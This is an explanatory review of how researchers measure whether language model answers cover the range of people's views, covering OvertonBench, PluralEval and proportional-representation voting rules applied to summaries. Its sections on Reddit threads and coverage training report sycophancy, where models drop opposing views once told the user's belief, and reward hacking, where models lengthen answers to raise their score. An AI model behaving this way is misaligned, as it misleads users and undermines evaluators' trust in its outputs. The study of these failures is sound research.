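An average rating of how well a summary represents people doesn't show which views it left out. To find out, researchers list the views people hold on a question (the "reference views") and check which ones appear in an answer. Counting the matches is simple, but it is much harder to decide which views belong on the list and what counts as a match.

### Five formulas

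Suppose there are n reference views, and let c_i be 1 if the answer represents view i and 0 if it doesn't. Coverage is the share of the views that the answer represents:

(1/n) Σ c_i.

Prevalence-weighted coverage counts people instead of views. If a share p_i of the population holds view i, it is

Σ p_i c_i.

Validity concerns the opposite error, which is presenting views that nobody holds:

(views in the answer that match a reference view) / (all views in the answer).

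An answer about the town's main street might present view A (close it), view B (close it with exemptions) and a proposal that nobody in the thread supports, to close it only in school holidays. Its coverage is 2/3, its weighted coverage is 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 and its validity is 2/3. Without a check on validity, a model could score perfectly on coverage by listing every position it can generate. Computer scientists usually call coverage "recall" and validity "precision".

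The other two formulas describe many answers to the same question. Let q_i be the share of a model's answers that support view i. Entropy measures how varied the answers are:

−Σ q_i log₂ q_i.

It is 0 if every answer supports the same view, and highest if all views are equally common. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the model's shares are from the population's. With m_i as the average of p_i and q_i, it is

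½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i/m_i),

which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap at all. Here are both measures for four possible models of the street dispute, with C as the view that the street should stay open.

| Shares of the model's answers (A / B / C) | Coverage across all answers | Entropy | Divergence from the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 25 / 15, the same as the people | 100% | 1.35 | 0 |
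| 30 / 25 / 45, the same as the comments | 100% | 1.54 | 0.09 |
| 15 / 25 / 60, with A and C swapped | 100% | 1.35 | 0.21 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 33% | 0 | 0.24 |

Entropy is the same for the first and third models, and it is highest for the model that copies the comments. It therefore shows whether a model is repetitive but not whether its proportions are right. Coverage is also the same for the first three models.

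### OvertonBench

The most thorough test of coverage so far is OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues built around people's own judgments of whether an answer represents them. They recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the census on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and tested eight language models on 60 questions. Fifteen questions were political and 45 were about everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. For each of three questions, a participant:

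1. wrote a short statement of their own view
2. rated how well each of the eight models' answers represented that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully)
3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people.

The researchers then sorted participants into groups with similar votes and treated each group as one view. They adapted the software from Polis, an online tool for large discussions that also looks for statements supported across groups. The software splits off people who are far from every existing group, merges similar groups, and compares two people's votes only on statements both have seen. An answer covers a view if that group's average rating of the answer is at least 4.

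This method doesn't need a language model to decide which opinions are the same. The groups overlap somewhat, since people agreed with 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Part of that gap is automatic, because the software formed the groups from the same votes.

On gun control, the software found six views. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, one that favoured stricter laws (61% of participants) and one that mixed regulation with gun rights (5%). Its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. The other seven models scored zero on both measures, so their answers covered none of the six views, including the majority view.

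Across all 60 questions, the models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. DeepSeek V3 scored highest and Gemma 3 27B lowest, but only Gemma's score clearly differed from the average. If each group could choose whichever of the eight answers represented it, coverage would rise to 0.687, which still leaves out almost a third of the views.

A hypothetical model that covered only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.524. Surprisingly, seven of the eight models scored lower, and DeepSeek V3 scored only slightly higher, at 0.530. Larger groups did give slightly higher ratings (a correlation of 0.25), but models often failed to cover the majority too, which suggests that popularity bias isn't the whole problem.

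### What the scores depend on

One reason may be the rating question. Someone who wants stricter gun laws might give a 3 to an answer that fairly states their view alongside five others, because most of the answer isn't about their view. The rating reflects both whether an answer includes a view and how far it favors that view. It may therefore be impossible for any single answer to get a perfect score of 1. The researchers didn't include an answer written to state every group's view, which would have tested this.

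Group size also affects the scores. Averages usually become steadier as groups grow, so a small group is more likely to reach the cut-off average of 4 by luck. Suppose half of the people who hold a view would rate an answer 5 and half would rate it 2, for a true average of 3.5. A group of one then counts as covered half the time, and a group of thirty only about 5% of the time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest instead that ratings in large groups may be noisier, which would make it harder for an answer to reach the cut-off.

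Many groups in the data contain only one person. About 60 people answered each question, and the software found an average of 9.6 views on the political questions and 7.1 on the others. On whether to ban gay conversion therapy, it found 13. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer covered two of these, a coverage of 0.15, and o4-mini's covered five, a coverage of 0.38. Their weighted coverage was closer, at 0.82 and 0.87, a difference of about three people. On diversity programmes, Claude's score of 0.25 came from a single participant.

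The cut-off of 4 is also a judgment. When the researchers tried lower cut-offs, down to 3.6, the top three models stayed the same. The full ranking typically had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.64 with the original, which means about five of the 28 pairs of models switched order. The unweighted scores are better for showing that models leave out many views than for ranking the models. Requiring at least five people per view would make the scores more reliable but would ignore the rarest opinions.

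### Coverage and neutrality

A model that people see as politically neutral does not necessarily cover more views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage on the 15 political questions with results from an earlier study, in which Americans compared pairs of answers and judged which way they leaned. Across the seven models in both studies, those seen as more neutral tended to cover fewer views (a correlation of −0.41). The model with the highest coverage, o4-mini, was among those that people saw as most slanted.

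This could happen if a model appears neutral by giving one inoffensive, centrist answer that few people recognise as their own. But with only seven models, the plausible range for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to +0.50, so there may be no relationship, or even a positive one. The result does show that developers can't use perceived neutrality as a substitute for measuring coverage.

### Scores for newer models

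The eight models date from early 2025 or before. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also scored three models from the second half of 2025 on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini.

Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted how each participant would rate the newer models' answers, which no participant had rated. It based each prediction on the person's written view and their ratings of other answers to the same question. On the original models, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Predicting the average of a person's other ratings was off by 0.70 points, so Gemini added little beyond knowing how generously someone rated.

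The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and human scores, but this overstates the judge's accuracy. They replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with the judge's and kept those of the other seven, so most of each ranking could hardly change. Comparing all eight predicted scores in their table with the eight human scores gives a rank correlation of only 0.26, or 0.68 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge greatly overrated.

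The judge's coverage scores were typically wrong by about 0.05, while the human scores for the original models ranged only from 0.22 to 0.36. The new scores therefore provide no evidence that models improved during 2025, and they are too imprecise to identify the best of the newer models.

### Claims from Reddit threads

Surveys are slow and expensive, so PluralEval takes its reference views from online discussions, which already contain many opinions. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) applied it to WildSCOPE, a collection of about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. They split each comment into claims that each expressed one opinion, grouped claims with the same meaning and summarised each group as one reference view. A language model then judged whether an answer expressed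 each view, which gave the answer's coverage and validity.

The researchers asked models to list opinions that people might hold, sometimes after telling them what the user believed. Models that were told the user's belief covered fewer opinions, and the missing ones were mainly opposing views. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. A user who asks for the range of opinions has given no reason to leave out the ones they disagree with, so the omission is hard to defend as good service. A resident who mentions that she drives to the shops could get a shorter list of reasons for closing the main street to cars than a neighbour who mentions that he cycles.

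Models also became worse at judging which views were popular when users stated a belief. In one test on personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 had to pick which of two views had received more votes. Its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the question included the user's belief.

This test treats votes as the correct measure of a view's popularity. The researchers add up the scores of all the comments behind a view, so one reader who upvotes ten similar comments counts ten times. A model that correctly said most people in the street thread support A would lose marks, because B has more upvotes. The test therefore measures how well models predict Reddit votes, not how well they know what people think.

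The coverage scores also depend on a lenient judge. It agreed with human raters on 80 of 100 pairs, where guessing would get about half right, and most of its errors were treating subtly different opinions on the same topic as a match. Mundada and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models, because the judge is equally lenient towards all of them. That seems likely but isn't certain, because a model that writes vaguely would benefit more from leniency than one that writes precisely.

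Some training methods may reduce sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested one on posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Among the models compared, the one trained this way was the least likely to excuse people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. When given each side's account of the same conflict, it was also the least likely to tell both sides that they were right. These results concern the model's verdicts, so they don't show whether its answers include more views.

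### Topics and perspectives

A model can mention everything that people talk about and still present only one or two ways of looking at it. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, distinguished topics from perspectives using Goodreads reviews of 100 books. They grouped sentences with similar meanings into topics, such as the plot or how long the author takes to write. They then counted how many of each review's sentences fell under each topic, and sorted the reviews of each book into five groups, which they call perspectives.

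Five models wrote reviews of the same books, first with a plain instruction and then with a different persona for each review. The table shows the percentage of topics and perspectives from human reviews that appeared at least once in the models' reviews.

| Model | Topics, plain | Topics, personas | Perspectives, plain | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4 | 65.5 | 35.9 | 50.4 |
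| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 92.2 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.8 | 97.9 | 28.5 | 33.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 43.4 | 39.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3 | 69.1 | 38.4 | 44.4 |

A separate set of human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. With personas, Gemini covered nearly every topic but only a third of the perspectives, the lowest share of any model.

Personas also brought the proportions of topics closer to those in human reviews. Gemini's Jensen–Shannon divergence fell from 0.22 to 0.12, and its entropy rose from 3.85 to 4.49 bits. Human reviews had an entropy of 5.02 bits, equivalent to about 32 equally common topics, compared with 22 for Gemini with personas. Star ratings also varied less than human ones. With personas, GPT-4.1 mini's average rating was 3.48, almost the same as the human average of 3.52, but its ratings varied only about half as much because it rarely gave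 the very high or very low ratings that people give.

The method measures less than the word "perspective" suggests. Two reviewers who discuss the same plot and characters can land in the same group even if one admires the book and the other can't finish it. The researchers also counted the sentences on each topic instead of using the topic's share of the review, so the groups may partly separate long reviews from short ones. If so, a model whose answers are all about the same length would miss some groups for that reason alone. With only five groups per book, missing one lowers coverage by 20 percentage points. The gap between 34% and 98% is too large to dismiss, but it may reflect the length and topics of the reviews as much as the opinions in them.

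Majer and colleagues checked whether models could have learned from such reviews. They estimate that DataComp-LM's web text contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews, most of them from book pages, which display up to 30 reviews each. If Goodreads chooses those 30 by likes, popularity had already narrowed the range of views before any model was trained on the reviews.

### A human baseline

The book-review study is easier to interpret than OvertonBench because it shows how well people do on the same test. Yang, Wenger and So (2026) also use a human baseline in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. They collected human responses to open-ended tasks, such as listing unusual uses for an object or writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They then measured what share of these responses resembled at least one of a model's responses, and compared it with the share that resembled a response from a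 second human sample of equal size.

| Task | Coverage, models | Coverage, people | Validity, models | Validity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses of an object | 35% | 89% | 94% | 90% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 47% | 89% | 97% | 90% |

Validity here is the share of responses that resemble at least one response in the human reference sample. The models scored higher than people on validity, so they rarely strayed outside what people write, and their weakness was a narrow range. They mostly missed unusual responses but covered common ones fairly well. More random word choice widened the range but lowered validity somewhat. For the unusual uses, coverage rose from 21% to 50% and validity fell from 97% to 92%.

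These tasks don't involve political opinions, and the five models were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. But the study shows how much coverage depends on the definition of "similar". When Yang and colleagues repeated the first task with strict, medium and loose definitions, the models reached 21%, 40% and 60% of the human level. A coverage score is hard to interpret without a human score under the same definition.

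### How finely to split views

Researchers who study opinions face the same choice when they decide what counts as one view. Suppose an answer about the main street gives four reasons for closing it (A), mentions exemptions (B) and leaves out C. If the reference views are A, B and C, the answer's coverage is 2/3. If the researchers split C into four reasons (deliveries, disabled access, lost trade and traffic on side streets), the same answer scores 2/6. If they instead split A into its four reasons, it scores 5/6.

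Splitting views by reasons also favours people who write a lot. C's supporters wrote the most comments in the street thread, so a method that builds its list from claims could give C the most entries even though C has the fewest supporters.

Language models tend to overcount the opinions in a text, often because they treat a new wording as a new opinion. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) started with 762 short arguments on 100 topics from the debating site Kialo. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each in the style of Reddit comments. They then joined several versions into one passage and asked 12 models how many different opinions it contained. On the 47 passages that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% were too low.

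People also found the task hard, giving the right number for only 44.0% of passages, compared with 36.2% for the best model. Their average error of 1.01 was slightly larger than GPT-4o mini's 0.94. When people can't reliably recover the official number of opinions, that number is partly a convention. Researchers could therefore report coverage at two levels, one for positions and one for reasons. The answer above would then get credit for including B and lose marks for leaving out C, however many reasons anyone listed.

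### Whose views are on the list

A list of views can only include those the researchers could observe. OvertonBench measures coverage of the views of English-speaking Americans. PluralEval measures coverage of views posted in a few Reddit forums, whose users are disproportionately male. If the town's delivery drivers never joined the thread, an answer could leave out their reasons and still get full marks. Wu and Bodhwani argue that every test of coverage should name its population and record who judged each view to be reasonable.

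Reddit can also introduce popularity bias into the test, depending on what researchers take from it. Nie and colleagues took PERSPECTRA's arguments from Kialo. They also collected up to 100 Reddit comments from each thread, starting with the highest-scoring, but used them only for wording and detail, so votes had little influence on which views counted. PluralEval takes its views from Reddit, so any view that Reddit's users drove away is missing from its list.

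This is worse than an ordinary gap in the data, because the models learned from some of the same forums. If downvoted opinions are missing from both the training text and the reference list, a model gets no penalty for leaving them out, and its score would be highest where it shares the list's bias. A survey like the one behind OvertonBench avoids this problem because it asks people directly, including those who never post. However, a language model wrote some of the statements that early participants in that survey voted on, though participants' own statements soon outnumbered them.

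A list of views can also include too much, because the coverage formula doesn't exclude false beliefs. An answer that correctly says last year's trial closure happened could lose marks for not representing the people who deny it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by choosing questions about values.

### Training for coverage

Once coverage is a number, developers can train a model to increase it. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, did this with small open models. Each model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Leaving aside the steps in which the researchers award points, the reward is roughly

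1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format.

Uniqueness is the share of the answer's perspectives that don't repeat one another, and format adds at most 0.2 for a clear layout. To calculate coverage, a small program compares the sentences in the answer with the reference views. A sentence and a view match only if each is the other's closest match and they are similar enough. Each can match only once, so a model can't get points twice for the same idea.

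Without the uniqueness term, a model's answers kept getting longer during training. The researchers describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score without doing what they wanted. Adding the term made length level off without reducing coverage. But when the researchers gave the two terms equal weight, the test score for questions with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

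The reward has no term for validity. If an answer about the street adds the school-holiday proposal that nobody supports, its coverage stays the same and its uniqueness stays perfect. An extra guess like this doesn't lower the reward, and it might raise it by matching a reference view. Fu and colleagues don't report how many of the perspectives in the trained models' answers people actually hold, so it is unclear how much the models learned to guess.

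The table compares each model before training, when it was told to give several perspectives, with the same model after training, when it was not. The first test uses questions like those in training and scores from 0 to 100 how strongly an answer implies the reference views. The second is an adjusted version of OvertonBench.

| Model | Own test, instructed | Own test, trained | OvertonBench, instructed | OvertonBench, trained |
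|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

Training helped on both tests, but much more on the researchers' own, where Qwen3 8B improved by 73%, compared with 27% on OvertonBench. It beat GPT-5.4 on the researchers' test but not on OvertonBench. Part of what the models learned was probably the style of the training data. A language model generated the reference views in that data, and people then checked them, removing or editing some. Checkers are less likely to notice a missing view than a bad one, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

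The OvertonBench scores in this table can't be compared directly with the original ones. Fu and colleagues used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two studies share no model that could link their results. Before any training for coverage, the small Llama model scored 0.343 on the political questions, higher than the human-rated scores of seven of the eight original models, all of them much larger. Telling a model to give several perspectives may raise its score that much, or the new judge may give higher scores for the same answers. Until people rate some of these answers, GPT-5.4's score of 0.441 isn't evidence that models now cover more views than they did in early 2025.

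This training also doesn't reward a model for dividing space fairly. The model could write nine sentences on closing the street and one on leaving it open, and still earn the full reward for coverage. Rules for proportional representation, from the study of elections, address how much of a limited space each group should get.

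## Choosing a proportional set of views

Suppose a summary of the street thread has room for only four statements. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine individual preferences into joint decisions, treat this as a committee election. The statements are the candidates, the four winners form the slate, and each of the 100 people votes by approving as many statements as they like.

View A (close the street) has 60 supporters, B (close it with exemptions) has 25, and C (leave it open) has 15. If people approve only statements for their own side, ranking by total approval gives all four places to A. Even a bare majority can take every place. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) point out in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that if 51% of voters approve the same full set of candidates and the other 49% approve different ones, the 49% get nobody.

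A proportional method starts from a quota. With n people and k places, each place stands for n/k people, which is 25 here. Imagine that each person has one token and filling a place takes 25 tokens. A's supporters can fill two places and have 10 tokens left. B's supporters can fill one and have none left. C's supporters have only 15 tokens, so they can't fill a place. The 25 unspent tokens can fill the fourth place only if everyone who still has tokens accepts the same statement. A's and C's supporters might both accept "Let the whole town vote on it", for instance.

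Each person gets one token, however much they write. C's supporters wrote 45% of the comments and B's comments got half the upvotes, but neither changes how many places either group can buy with its tokens.

A slate with two statements for A, one for B and one for C would be proportional and cover every view. But proportionality doesn't require covering every view, because three statements for A and one for B also give each group at least as many places as it is entitled to. Sometimes no proportional slate can cover every view. Suppose nine of C's supporters want the street left as it is, and the other six want it open with a lower speed limit. There are then four views for four places, so covering every view gives A's sixty supporters only one place, when they are entitled to two.

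Whoever sets the length of a summary also decides which minorities have a claim to be in it. With seven places on the slate, the quota falls to 14.3, and C's fifteen supporters can secure a place if they stay united.

### Justified representation

Aziz and colleagues turned the idea of a claim into a precise test. Write A_i for the set of statements that person i approves and W for the slate. The slate satisfies justified representation (JR) if, for every group S of people,

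|S| ≥ n/k and ∩A_i ≠ ∅ together imply that W ∩ A_i ≠ ∅ for at least one i in S.

If a group is at least as large as the quota and its members all approve the same statement, the slate must include a statement that at least one of them approves. A slate of four statements for A fails this test because none of B's 25 supporters approves any of them. The test covers every possible group, so nobody has to decide in advance which groups matter.

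JR is a weak requirement. If just one of B's supporters also approves a statement about road safety from A's side, four statements for A pass the test, although the other 24 still have nothing. JR also never gives a group a claim to more than one place. Two stronger versions apply to a group of at least ℓn/k people who all approve the same ℓ statements, where ℓ is any whole number up to k:

- Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires |W ∩ (∪A_i)| ≥ ℓ, so the slate must include ℓ statements that each have at least one supporter in the group.
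- Extended justified representation (EJR) requires |W ∩ A_i| ≥ ℓ for at least one person i in the group, so one member must approve ℓ statements on the slate.

EJR implies PJR, which implies JR, as *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) notes. An example shows how EJR and PJR differ. Fifty people might all approve two statements, about safety and clean air, while half of them also approve one about noise and the other half approve one about cafés. A four-place slate with the noise and café statements satisfies PJR for this group but not EJR, because no member approves two statements on it.

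That slate may still be good. If 25 of the other 50 people support one of the remaining two statements and 25 support the other, every statement on the slate represents exactly 25 people who approve it. Sánchez-Fernández and Elkind (2016), in *Proportional Justified Representation*, call this perfect representation. They proposed PJR because EJR can rule out such slates, though they also show that EJR gives stronger guarantees of average voter satisfaction.

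Proportional approval voting, a rule Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, always satisfies EJR. A person who approves j statements on the slate adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j to the slate's score, so each additional statement that person approves adds less.

| Slate | Total approvals | People with a statement they approve | Thiele's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four for A | 240 | 60 | 125 |
| Three for A, one for B | 205 | 85 | 135 |
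| Two for A, one for B, one for C | 160 | 100 | 130 |

Each column has a different winner. Thiele's rule gives the fourth place to A because a third statement for sixty people adds 60/3 = 20 points, while a first statement for C's supporters adds only 15. *The Price of Justified Representation* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2021) studies how much total approval and coverage a slate can lose when it has to satisfy JR or EJR. The third slate seems better for a summary meant to show the range of opinion, but a developer would have to require coverage separately.

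### Falling thresholds

Approval is a crude measure, because people like some statements more than others. Aziz and Lee's (2017) expanding approvals rule handles this by starting with a strict standard of approval and relaxing it step by step. Their version uses rankings, counting only each person's top choice at first, then their top two, and so on. The same idea works with ratings, as in this example with scores out of 10.

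| Statement | A's supporters (60) | B's supporters (25) | C's supporters (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the street makes it safer | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Closing the street cleans the air | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Closing the street helps cafés | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Close it with exemptions | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Leave it open | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Let the whole town vote | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Everyone starts with one token, and a place again costs 25:

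1. At a threshold of 10, A's supporters buy the safety statement and have 35 tokens left. B's supporters buy the exemptions statement and have none left. C's supporters can't afford theirs.
2. At 9, A's supporters buy the clean air statement, which leaves them with 10 tokens.
3. At 8, they also approve the café statement but can't afford it.
4. At 5, A's and C's supporters both approve the town vote, and their 10 and 15 tokens pay for it.

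If the supporters of a statement contribute equally to the tokens it requires, each of A's supporters has a sixth of a token left for the last step, so all sixty have to approve the fourth statement. With this quota, filling the last place always takes every remaining token, so the place goes to the statement with the highest minimum rating among the people who still have tokens.

The result depends on the quota. Aziz and Lee recommend a quota slightly above n/(k + 1), which is about 20.1 here. After the first three purchases, A's supporters then have 19.7 tokens left, B's have 4.9 and C's have 15. At a threshold of 6, A's and B's supporters can buy the café statement together, so C's supporters no longer influence the fourth place. A smaller quota is usually defended on the grounds that it ensures a slight majority of voters gets a slight majority of places.

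The rule also works when supporters of a view haven't agreed beforehand on who expressed it best. In one of Aziz and Lee's examples, nine voters fill three places. Six of them rank the same candidates in the same order, while the other three like similar candidates but each have a different favourite. The six get two places. The other three get one when the rule reaches third choices, because all three voters have the same two candidates in their top three.

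Single transferable vote, the system that Ireland and Australia use, also protects such groups, but extra support can make a candidate lose. Aziz and Lee give an example with 100 voters and one winner, in which candidate a wins the final round by 51 votes to 49. If two voters then move a from second place to first, a different rival is eliminated early and a loses the final round by 40 to 60. On a discussion site that used this system, upvoting a comment could cause its removal. The expanding approvals rule avoids some but not all such failures.

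### Statements that nobody has written yet

Every rule so far chooses from existing statements, and perhaps nobody in the thread suggested a town vote. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, have a language model write new statements and predict how people would rate them. Each round of their process has three steps:

1. The model writes a statement that a quota of the remaining people will rate highly. More exactly, it tries to maximise the lowest rating among the statement's n/k keenest supporters.
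2. The model predicts how each remaining person would rate the statement.
3. The process matches the n/k people with the highest predicted ratings to the statement, sets them aside and starts again with the rest.

If the model did both tasks perfectly, the slate would satisfy what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Write u_i(x) for person i's rating of statement x, and ω(i) for the statement that represents person i. Each statement has to represent n/k people, give or take rounding. There must then be no group S of at least n/k people, no statement x and no rating θ such that

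u_i(x) ≥ θ and u_i(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S.

This guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, including ones the model never produced. It also requires the model to process many people's opinions at once. With 100 people and a slate of four statements, no method can guarantee a balanced slate if the model processes at most 18 people's opinions at a time, however many times it is run. But the proof of this limit uses contrived opinions, in which each small set of people has its own favourite statement that nobody else likes. Fish and colleagues show that random samples are enough when opinions have more structure, and that the necessary sample size doesn't grow with the number of participants.

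The researchers tested the process on abortion policy with GPT-4o. One hundred US residents answered questions at length and rated five example statements on a scale from 0 to 6. When the researchers hid one of these ratings from GPT-4o, its prediction was off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted the higher one 86.7% of the time. GPT-4o was bad at working out which people could agree with one another, so the researchers used clustering software for that and had GPT-4o write a statement for each cluster.

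The process produced five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 residents then rated the statements, and the researchers matched twenty people to each one to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

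Asking GPT-4o for five statements after showing it all the answers did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well". To look for violations, the researchers searched for groups whose members all gave the same statement from the other slate at least a certain rating, such as "exceptionally", and all rated the statement matched to them below that rating. The largest such group had five people for the researchers' own slate and nine for the simple one. A violation requires twenty people, so they found none in either slate, though they could check only five alternative statements each time. The experiment shows that a short slate can represent most people well on this issue, but it gives much weaker evidence that the elaborate process is necessary.

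### What happens when the model is wrong

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how the guarantee weakens as the model makes mistakes. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that a larger group gets more words. Suppose nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each opinion, both the same length, satisfies ordinary JR and would get the full score for unweighted coverage, but a reader would think the group was evenly split. The balanced version gives nine tenths of the space to the opinion held by nine people.

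Their guarantee allows for four kinds of error. Predicted ratings may be wrong by up to β points. The statements that the model writes may fall short of the best possible ones by δ points, and may attract only a share γ of the supporters that they could. The model may also write as if the word limit were only a share μ of its real size, because GPT-4o tends to write less than it may. A group then has a guaranteed claim only if it is larger than usual by a factor of

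1/(γμ),

and even then its members may all end up as much as 2β + δ points below a rating they could all have had.

Suppose β and δ are both 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9. A group then needs 35 people instead of 25 to claim one of the four places, so B's supporters lose their claim. A group that is large enough may still be 2β + δ, or three points, worse off than it could be. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other process can improve on 2β + δ, so only a more accurate model would help. β is the largest error for any person, not the average, so if GPT-4o is wrong by 2.5 points even once, 2β covers the whole scale and the guarantee rules out nothing. In simulations with random errors, the slates were much more proportional than this worst case.

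Boehmer and colleagues built a working version, PROSE, and tried it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on suggestions from 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Each slate had about 160 words, or two per reviewer and four per resident. The table gives the average rating, from 1 to 6, that people would give the statement representing them. The figure in brackets is the share of 100 test statements that showed a violation of proportionality.

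| Method | Birth control, even mix of ratings | Birth control, uneven mix | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Clustering, then one statement per cluster | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| One prompt with all the texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| One prompt without the texts | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

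PROSE did best throughout the table. Oddly, GPT-4o represented the obesity patients better when it wasn't given their reviews than when it was. But GPT-4o supplied all the ratings, rather than the patients and residents themselves. It used a different prompt from the one inside PROSE, and the two sets of predictions agreed poorly. The test statements also came from PROSE's own run, so PROSE had already had the chance to choose them, which probably lowered its violation rate. The table mostly measures whether PROSE's slates satisfy the preferences GPT-4o predicts for these people.

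### Asking simulated people

PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes to produce each slate, which is far too slow for a chatbot. Simulation-augmented generation, a 2026 proposal from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, aims to do something similar while the user waits. When someone asks a contentious question, the system picks a suitable population, such as the user's country. A program called a router then selects a few simulated members of that population, which are language models that use information about particular people to answer as they would. Finally, a model combines their answers into one.

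Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, study how the router should choose. Their standard of fairness adapts PJR to ratings. Take any answer c that the router left out and any group S of at least ℓn/k people. The slate must include at least ℓ answers o for which

max r_i(o) ≥ min r_i(c),

where r_i is person i's rating and both the maximum and the minimum run over the people in S. Each of those ℓ answers must therefore please at least one member of the group as much as c pleases its least enthusiastic member. The expanding approvals rule with ratings always achieves this, and the researchers found a way to run it fast enough for a thousand or so simulated people.

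Running the rule directly would still require an answer from every simulated person. The router avoids this by using a small model that takes little compute to predict roughly what each person would say. It represents each prediction as a point, with similar opinions close together. The rule then runs on these points, growing a circle around each one, instead of lowering a threshold, until the people inside have enough tokens to buy a place. Only the people selected, perhaps ten out of a thousand, have to write an answer.

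A second result concerns how many people to simulate in the first place. For a population of N people, a random sample of

ln(2kN/p) / (2ε²)

people is enough to represent the whole population approximately on a given question, with a probability of at least 1 − p. Here ε is the extra share of the population that a group needs before it has a claim. With four places, p = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, a town of 20,000 needs about 3,000 simulated people and the whole world needs only about 5,600. (Kraiczy and colleagues' own example uses ten places, the world's population and ε = 0.03, and they give a sample of roughly 9,000. Their formula gives about 16,000, and 9,000 matches ε = 0.04.)

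The approximation weakens the guarantee considerably. With ε = 0.05, a group needs 30% of the population to claim one place in four, so B's supporters miss out again. The guaranteed ratings are also low. The theory treats each person's taste and each answer as a direction in space, and a rating is the cosine of the angle between them, from −1 to 1. If everyone in a group is within 20 degrees of some answer, the theorem guarantees only answers within 80 degrees of some member. A group that could have had a rating of 0.94 may therefore get 0.17. If the group's members are only within 45 degrees or more of an answer, the theorem guarantees nothing.

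Errors in the simulations weaken the result separately. If each simulated person's answer is within α degrees of what the real person thinks, and the cheap model's predictions are within η degrees of the simulated answers, an angle of β becomes

β + 2α + 4η.

With β = 20, α = 10 and η = 5, this gives an angle of 60 degrees, or a rating of 0.5. Researchers can measure η by generating all the answers and comparing them with the predictions, but measuring α would require knowing what the real people think about each new question.

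Kraiczy and colleagues tested the router on two datasets. One came from Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on those of others, and covered 310 Americans who had discussed the 2024 campus protests. The original session had only four questions, so the researchers generated 1,000 new ones. The other dataset came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers checked the results on 300 of its users. Each router chose a slate of three to ten people per question. At every slate size, the expanding approvals router satisfied the fairness condition more often than random choice or k-means, a standard clustering method. All three did worse as the slate grew, probably because longer slates entitle smaller groups to representation, and prediction errors matter more for small groups.

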